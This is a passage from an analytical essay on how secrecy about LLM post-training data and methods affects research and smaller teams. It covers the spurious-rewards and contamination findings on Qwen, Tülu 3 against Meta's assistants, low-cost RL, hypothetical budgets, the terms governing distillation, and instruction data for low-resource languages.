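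These reproductions support the second premise. A team with only the finished model would have had to guess far more than Huang and colleagues did. But secrecy wasn't the only obstacle. Huang and colleagues give three reasons why OpenAI's assistant pipeline was hard to reproduce: subtle details affect stability, general answers are hard to evaluate, and training takes a long time. Publishing everything would have helped mainly with the first. Engineers also had to study code that was already public. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) is a similar checklist for code that OpenAI wrote in 2019.

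### An outdated rule of thumb

Old information can persist. In a 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert recalls saying many times that a team needed about 10,000 high-quality instructions and 100,000 preferences. People had taken InstructGPT and other early projects as the default recipe, but by then the style and scale of their data looked outdated.

The rule's figures were far too low for the leading recipes. Llama 2 had used 14 times as many comparisons as the rule suggested, and Tülu 3, released later in 2024, used over 90 times as many instructions. Developers had also changed how they worked. Meta, for example, put Llama 3.1 through six rounds of preference training.

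Secrecy doesn't fully explain why the rule lasted. Meta had published Llama 2's figure a year earlier, and Anthropic had described repeated rounds of training in 2022. Readers of those reports could see that the leading developers were using more data and a different process. But a small group couldn't afford a million human comparisons. Model-written answers made it easy to enlarge an instruction set, and Lambert complains that too many open projects were still doing so while industry treated SFT as a starting point.

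Publishing the comparisons might not have helped much either. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face bought a small set of preferences and tried and failed to use one model's preference data for another. The rule is therefore a weak example of harm from secrecy. Lambert knew the field well, but his account is one person's recollection, and money probably mattered as much as missing information.

### When random rewards seemed to work

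A stronger example comes from research on RL with verifiable rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with increasingly poor substitutes. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, before training, and every reward improved it:

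| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards shouldn't teach a model mathematics, because they favour good and bad answers equally often. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers nearly always failed on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

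This was a problem because Qwen had become the standard model for such experiments. Shao and colleagues cite ten studies that relied mainly on it. They tested two of the proposed methods on other models, where the gains often disappeared. Some researchers may therefore have credited their methods with improvements that depended on Qwen's earlier training.

#### Three explanations

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, the ceiling is 0.024 for a token with a probability of 0.02 and 1.08 for a token with a probability of 0.9. The second token can never reach its ceiling because no probability exceeds 1. The limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so even random rewards can strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

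Qwen often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If these rates stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Using it in every answer would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent use of code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

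Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, neither model completed any problems this way. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

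Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement on them. They also found that the official chat format lowered the Qwen base model's initial score, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise links the gains to memorised answers and identifies the layers of the model that seem to be involved.

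*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that contamination is the full explanation. It argues that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Alibaba also hadn't kept everything secret. The paper notes that the company's report on the Qwen mathematics models lists training sources and acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 comes.

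#### What open checkpoints added

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, could study the question more directly because the Allen Institute had released OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from shortly afterward, when the developers had begun adding more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems.

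The earlier checkpoint started at 2.5% and gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which checkpoint had written the stored answers. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 or 13.7 points. One run of the later checkpoint reached 80%, but that was the best of 16 and far above the average. Memorised test answers can't easily explain gains on synthetic problems, so the model's earlier training must matter in some other way too.

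*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open. It concludes that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful, a practical lesson that all three explanations support.

#### How much was due to secrecy?

Researchers could have avoided much of the confusion by testing a second family of models, as Shao et al. and Wu et al. both recommend. Llama and OLMo 2 were available, so poor experimental design caused many of the misleading conclusions. Wu et al. also published their evidence of contamination about a month after the first paper on random rewards.

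With the full training data, researchers could have searched for the test questions directly. Instead, they had to infer contamination from what the model could reproduce. They still can't repeat Mao and colleagues' experiment on Qwen without its intermediate checkpoints.

The uncertainty also created extra work for later studies. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a method in which models reward their own answers, and includes an additional experiment with random rewards to show that contamination hadn't caused the results. The Allen Institute's researchers say in *Olmo 3* that undisclosed training data limits the study of how pretraining affects RL. They built an open version of the experiment, with RL data in five categories, and removed any overlap with the model's earlier training data.

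This episode is good evidence for the third premise. It also shows that releasing a model's parameters may not be enough, because Qwen was popular partly for being open-weight.

### What developers did publish, and their reasons for secrecy

Developers published some of their alignment work, so the first premise is too broad if it means that they published almost nothing. OpenAI released InstructGPT's labelling instructions and a detailed paper, and Anthropic published its HH (helpful and harmless) comparisons. Meta described how it had collected Llama 2's comparisons but did not release the data.

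Developers kept publishing methods after that. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Meta's Llama 3.1 paper and reports from Nvidia and Apple made the new standard recipe much clearer than he had expected. A member of Meta's team said they had chosen a simple training loop partly to make it reproducible. By mid-2024, outsiders had a reasonable account of the main steps but mostly lacked the data and detailed decisions behind them.

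Companies withhold these partly for commercial reasons. A company that spends millions of dollars on comparisons or experiments gains less from them if competitors can use the results for free. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose them to more legal claims.

Privacy is a better reason for secrecy in some cases. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers, who may have typed in personal or confidential information, and removing names wouldn't always protect them. A company could still publish its annotation instructions, the amount of data it used and its experimental results.

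The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep some safety data private. A list of borderline requests that a filter misses would help people get around it. But that risk doesn't justify secrecy about how many mathematics examples a developer used or which learning rates failed.

IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly everything Wan and colleagues ask for. They conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. That is probably right for basic facts, but rivals have less reason to copy IBM's small model for business customers than a frontier assistant, so IBM has less to lose from openness than OpenAI does.

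Secrecy could slow research even if companies had good reasons for it. But the commercial reason complicates the fourth premise, because companies might have spent less on data and experiments if they had been required to publish everything.

### Would progress have been faster?

Secrecy almost certainly led to duplicated work. Suppose ten teams each spend three months of an engineer's time working out details that one published paper could have supplied. If an engineer costs an assumed $250,000 a year, each team spends $62,500. A paper from the first team could have saved the other nine a total of $562,500.

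Money can be wasted without much delay, however. If all ten teams worked at the same time, they might lose three calendar months, not 30. If nobody else was waiting for the result, the field might lose almost no time.

The spread of DPO suggests that openness can speed up research. Researchers could try DPO without a vendor contract or a working PPO system. DPO and the UltraFeedback dataset were both published in 2023, and Hugging Face used them that year to build Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant. Huang and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, among the larger models trained with DPO by early 2024.

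But DPO was also much simpler than PPO, the method it replaced. The data and code for OpenAI's summarisation project, which used PPO, had been public since 2020, yet Huang and colleagues describe their 2024 work as the first open reproduction of how its results changed with model size. PPO did not spread as quickly despite this openness, so openness alone can't explain DPO's rapid adoption.

Zephyr also depended on closed work. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and Mistral had not disclosed the training data of Zephyr's base model. If OpenAI had earned less from its models and therefore developed GPT-4 later, Zephyr would have been slower to develop too. The example shows that published methods and data help other researchers, but not that complete openness would have produced better assistants sooner.

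R1 also influenced research soon after it was published. The Olmo 3 paper credits DeepSeek's open models, particularly R1-Zero, a version trained with RL directly from a base model, with helping to make RL a standard part of development. Many researchers then applied similar methods to Qwen, and some drew conclusions that didn't hold for other models. Access to methods and parameters sped up these experiments, but the results were harder to interpret because training data was missing.

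Predictions about what secrecy would prevent have also been wrong. Earlier in 2024, Lambert argued that an open equivalent of GPT-4 wouldn't match OpenAI's model. He later wrote that he had been right about the data staying private but wrong about the model, because Meta released Llama 3.1. Although OpenAI's data stayed private, a company with enough money could collect its own.

Secrecy probably delayed research into why training methods work more than it delayed the development of capable assistants. Researchers can build on a model without knowing its training data, but they need that data to separate the effects of RL from those of earlier training. Secrecy may have delayed this research by months in some cases, though no study has measured the delay. A fairer test than DPO's success would compare many methods of similar difficulty, some published with code and data and others without,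 and record how long outsiders took to reproduce and improve each.

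## Are smaller teams at a disadvantage?

Unlike large developers, small teams often can't afford to rediscover what their rivals keep private. They may also lack the money for data and computing, or find no vendor willing to take their order even when they have it. AI-generated labels have made ordinary training data cheaper, and open recipes have supplied much of the missing know-how for chat, mathematics and coding. Both help far less with expert work, safety testing and languages with little text online.

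### Price, access and know-how

The simplest disadvantage is that the same data costs smaller teams a larger share of their budget. A $500,000 contract for human comparisons takes half of an institute's $1 million budget but 0.5% of a company's $100 million budget.

Money doesn't guarantee access to a data vendor. Lambert compares finding one to getting Nvidia's newest processors, because both depend on whom the buyer knows. Vendors can organise only so many annotators at once, so they favour large orders and new customers with an influential brand or the prospect of large future revenue. A famous research group can therefore get better access than its budget suggests, while an unknown start-up may have to wait. Some vendors value famous names so much that they have listed companies as customers without working with them. This is one experienced buyer's account, and it gives no figures for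 how long small customers wait.

A team that does get a contract must also know how to use the data. First-time buyers can finish a contract without any meaningful gain on their tests, and Lambert thinks few organisations have the time and expertise to make full use of human preference data. Many new teams use AI labels or a ready-made reward model instead. Large companies also waste data, but they can afford to try again.

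### Tülu 3 against Meta's assistant

Tülu 3 is the best evidence that open recipes have closed the gap. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on a popular chat ranking had public post-training data. Ai2 announced in *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks* (2024) that now "anyone can post-train a model as good as GPT, Claude, and Gemini".

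The institute released versions of the model from after SFT, after DPO and after RL, so another team could start from any of them. It also published the instruction data, preference data and RL problems, a reward model, the training code, the tests, and a tool for finding test questions in training data. The report also describes methods that failed, which can save other teams from trying them.

Meta had built its own assistants from the same Llama 3.1 base models, so the comparison mostly reflects post-training. Lambert and colleagues give these scores:

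| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Meta 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Meta 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Safety (six tests combined) | 85.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.7 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68.2 | 71.2 | 83.1 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
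| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 |

At 405 billion parameters, Tülu 3 averaged 80.7 on ten tests and Meta's assistant 79.0.

Most of the lead comes from chat and safety. Without those two scores, the smallest Tülu model is ahead by about half a point on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model is behind by 0.3 points. The Tülu team also tracked results on these 12 tests while developing its recipe, which Meta had no reason to do. The safest conclusion is that an open recipe roughly matched Meta's post-training, with better results in chat and safety.

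Ai2's claim about GPT and Claude is too broad. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu model scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku and well above GPT-4o mini, but both were their makers' cheaper models. The largest Tülu model came within a point of GPT-4o. These results predate most of the industry's spending on RL tasks and simulated workplaces, so they can't show that the gap is still closed in 2026.

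Tülu 3 was not a small project either. Its guessed cost is over $1 million, on top of the base model, which Meta had paid for. Smaller teams benefit because they can start from the finished recipe.

### One machine, one graphics card

Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, followed such a recipe on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors. One researcher did the work in a matter of weeks, using open data from Hugging Face's SmolLM3 project. The introduction names Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, but the description of the experiment names the 1B version.

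| After this stage | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 13% |
| Extra training on reasoning data | 34% | 15% |
| SFT | 37% | 46–52% |
| Preference training | 37% | 61% |
| RL on mathematics | 72% | 57% |

The 61% is for answers without written reasoning. Meta's own assistant scored 47% on that test, so the small project beat it on one skill. On GPQA, a hard science test, the small project's model stayed between 21% and 28% throughout, about what random guessing would score.

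The project was limited more by memory than by a lack of knowledge. Preference training keeps a second copy of the model in memory for reference, so Siri had to cut the maximum length of the examples from 24,576 tokens to 8,192. This excluded the long reasoning examples, which may explain why the model got better at following instructions but worse at science.

Model size would limit a smaller team long before the training recipe did. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and the extra reasoning stage used 140 billion tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that stage would take about ten days on eight A100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A 70-billion-parameter model would take almost two years on the same hardware, assuming it fitted in memory.

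*PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) reduced the memory needed for RL enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The run took less than eight hours and cost $4.71.

Standard RL software keeps two 16-bit copies of the model, one for writing answers and one for training. It also keeps a 32-bit copy, so that rounding doesn't erase small updates, and running averages of past updates, which take twice as much space as the 32-bit copy. The total is 113 gibibytes, far more than one card holds. PocketRL uses a single 16-bit copy for everything and stores each weight's rounding error in half a byte.

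The running averages shrink through some linear algebra. For one layer of the network, the full update direction is the matrix

G = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …

where x_t is the layer's input at token t and g_t measures how the layer's output should change. The inputs mostly vary along a few directions. Chung and Du find these directions, put them in a narrow matrix Q, and store only the product GQ. With 128 directions, this keeps about 45% of G's squared size, while randomly chosen directions keep 7%. Total memory falls to 18 gibibytes.

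The trained model averaged 43.0% on six mathematics tests. Six published models built from the same base averaged 42.1%, and Chung and Du estimate that training them cost between $54 and $1,077 each. The base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved with random rewards, so the trained model's rise from 30% to 80% on MATH-500 is poor evidence of learning. The cost comparison is sounder because all seven models share that base. On a 2025 competition held after the base model's release, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.5%.

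The $4.71 covers one run of a known method on problems with known answers. It does not cover the search in which an AI agent found the method, or any chat training or safety work.

Searching still takes a lot of computing time for a group with one machine. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of pretraining data, used about 51,000 GPU-hours, including preliminary work and failed jobs. That would take eight GPUs almost nine months. But the study's smallest trial models took only 0.2 GPU-hours each, so eight GPUs could train all 3,072 in under four days. A small group can do original research of this kind with tiny models, though it may be unable to confirm the results on models large enough to be useful.

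### Three budgets

The three budgets below are hypothetical, with invented quantities. They use prices of $2 per GPU-hour, $5 per human comparison, $0.02 per AI-labelled pair (the upper figure in *Human or Synthetic?*), $1,000 per expert task and $250,000 per year of an engineer's time.

- **University group.** One researcher spends three months training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight processors. The group downloads its instruction data and buys 100,000 AI-labelled pairs, 1,000 human comparisons to check them, 100 safety examples from a clinician and 100 test questions. It also runs seven public agent tests once.
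- **Institute.** Two people work for a year with 100,000 GPU-hours. They buy a million model-written answers at a cent each, $10,000 of AI preference scores, 10,000 human comparisons, 100 expert tasks, 300 safety examples and 300 test questions. They also pay for as much red-teaming as Anthropic's 2022 project and run a coding test on 20 checkpoints.
- **Leading developer.** Two hundred people work for a year with 20 million GPU-hours. The company buys 25,000 written answers, as many comparisons as Meta did for Llama 2, 20,000 expert tasks and 20 copies of office software. It writes its own safety policy, hires 350 red-teamers, has engineers review a coding test and builds a simulated network for security tests.

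| Component | University group | Institute | Leading developer | Do AI labels and open data cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | $0 | $10,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Preference data | $7,000 | $60,000 | $8 million | Yes, except human checks |
| Reward model | None (uses DPO) | $400 | $10,000 | Already small |
| Expert tasks | $0 | $100,000 | $26 million | Hardly |
| Safety policy, examples and red-teaming | $5,000 | $75,000 | $1.2 million | Partly |
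| Evaluation | $5,800 | $31,300 | $0.9 million | Running tests no, building them partly |
| Other computing | $34,600 | $200,000 | $40 million | Only by avoiding trials |
| Staff | $62,500 | $500,000 | $50 million | Only by avoiding trials |
| Total | About $115,000 | About $977,000 | About $126 million | |

AI labels matter most to the university group. Buying 100,000 human comparisons instead of 100,000 AI-labelled pairs would cost it $500,000, which is more than four times its whole budget but about 0.4% of the leading developer's. AI labels nearly eliminate the group's price disadvantage for this component, provided the AI judge is good enough for the task.

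Staff and computing make up about 85% of the university group's spending and over 70% of the other two budgets. A published recipe reduces both because a team can skip some trials. The university group could repeat the final SFT run of Tülu 3 8B in about a day, or 90 times in three months if it did nothing else. But if it changes the base model, the language or the purpose, it has to start running trials again.

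Public money can pay for a much larger project. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, says the project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours. That would cost $18 million at $2 an hour, and one eight-GPU machine would take 128 years to supply it. The figure includes a great deal of pretraining, which the three budgets exclude. A publicly funded team can therefore be small beside OpenAI and still have far more resources than most universities.

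### Teachers and their terms

Open datasets often contain the output of closed models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 285,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the Allen Institute also trained its Olmo models on output from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia trained its recent Nemotron models largely on output from Chinese open-weight models.

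Providers restrict how customers can use model output for training. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbids customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. The two exceptions are fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and building classifiers and similar tools that customers don't distribute or sell. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for summarising, searching or sorting text, but rules out general-purpose chatbots and any use of Claude's answers as training targets.

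These terms probably apply to AI-generated labels as well as answers. A ranking is also output, so a team that has GPT-4o rank answers for a rival chatbot appears to be using output to develop it. A pharmacy's assistant hardly competes with ChatGPT, but training it to imitate Claude's answers would still seem to break Anthropic's rule. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five providers' terms from the point of view of academic researchers and found substantial variation, so a team can infer little about what one provider permits from another's terms.

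Providers have rarely enforced the terms. Interconnects reports only one known prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts before the recent disputes with Chinese developers. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly". Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point to many repeated violations and question whether such terms mean much in practice.

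In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The post calls distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method". In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms.

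Volume alone is a poor way to tell abuse from ordinary research. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, about half the number of examples that closed models wrote for Tülu 3. A detection system that relied mainly on volume could also flag university groups. The stronger complaint concerns false identities and evasion of access limits.

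Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft under current US law. Copyright doesn't protect text without a human author, and answers available to any customer are hard to call trade secrets. Breaking a provider's terms generally isn't a computer crime, although using false accounts to get around a ban might be. That reduces the legal risk for an honest small team, but a provider can still close its account during a project.

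New laws on distillation could put smaller teams at a greater disadvantage. In April 2026, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill against what it calls AI model theft, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, though its science adviser also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, warns that broad restrictions, especially on Chinese open-weight models, would hurt Western academics and smaller companies most. He helped to build Olmo and so has a stake in the outcome, but the budgets support his point. The university group has no alternative to AI labels because it can't spend $8 million on human comparisons, as some companies can.

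The obvious way to avoid the terms is to use an open-weight teacher, if its licence allows it. But an open teacher may have learned from a closed one. The SFT version of Tülu 3, which wrote the answers in *Human or Synthetic?*, learned from GPT-4o. It isn't clear how far along such a chain a provider's terms could apply.

### Expert tasks and safety tests

Open data offers no cheap substitute for most tasks written by experts. In the budgets above, the institute can afford 100 of these tasks and the leading developer 20,000. A hundred may be enough for a narrow product, such as an assistant for one type of tax return, but not for an assistant that must work across dozens of professions. Smaller organisations sometimes have their own experts. A hospital can ask its pharmacists to write tasks, though this takes up their time, and it may know better than an outside vendor which mistakes matter.

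Safety testing is harder on small teams because much of it is a fixed cost. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on red-teaming in 2022, which is more than half the university group's budget and about 0.05% of the leading developer's. A weaker model used by fewer people may need less testing, but the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the budget.

A team that copies a good recipe still needs to test its model. Between SFT and the final model, Tülu 3 8B's safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5, while its chat quality score on AlpacaEval rose from 12.4 to 34.5. A team that measured only chat quality would have missed the drop in safety. Lambert and colleagues reserved unseen tests for their other main skills but not for safety, so they couldn't check whether their safety results would hold on a fresh test. Siri's four tests covered mathematics, science and following precise instructions, and the PocketRL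 model was tested only on mathematics.

Small teams can download safety prompts and have a model grade the answers, which is a cheap way to catch known kinds of failure. They still need people who understand their product's users to find new kinds of failure or faults specific to the product.

### Languages with little data

Most open instruction data is of limited use to a team whose users speak Zarma, a West African language with over six million speakers. In *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) built 50,000 instruction pairs each for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde.

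They had a small Mistral model write instructions in French on 20 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated each instruction into Zarma and answered it. A second Gemini model checked the drafts against 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and glossaries. It accepted 42,902 drafts, corrected 2,535 and flagged 4,563 that it couldn't correct. Five native speakers reviewed the corrected and flagged drafts.

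Keita and colleagues estimate that this reduces the cost of human checking from $20,000 to $2,400, assuming a professional charges 40 cents a pair and reviews 6,000 pairs instead of all 50,000. Generating the drafts adds only $45. The Zarma reviewers had 7,098 pairs to check, which would cost $2,839 at the same rate, so the saving is about 86% rather than the reported 88%. The reviewers were volunteers, so these amounts estimate what professional review would have cost.

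The saving also depends on Gemini already knowing some Zarma. A team using Llama 3 8B, which makes errors in 95% of its drafts, would probably pay more for checking than the estimated figure of about $2,400. In a test on 200 sentences with deliberate errors, the checker's suggestions included the exact correction for only 34%. If it repaired that share of 47,500 faulty drafts, people would have to deal with the other 31,350, at a cost of about $12,500.

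The data produced working assistants. Keita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on it and compared this version with the same model trained on machine-translated instructions. Native speakers preferred the InstructLR version in 78% of comparisons for Zarma and 84% for Bambara. They rated its correctness at 2.9 out of 5 in Zarma and 4.0 in Bambara, so the Zarma assistant was still often wrong. The reviewers had checked grammar and fluency but not facts, so Gemini's factual errors could pass into the training data.

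The method needs major changes to work for a language that no existing model can write. A team working in such a language has to pay for human writing at the start, and probably for human preference labels later, because an AI judge that can't read the language can't rank answers in it. The team would also need safety examples and tests in that language. AI labels have cut these costs for teams working in English.
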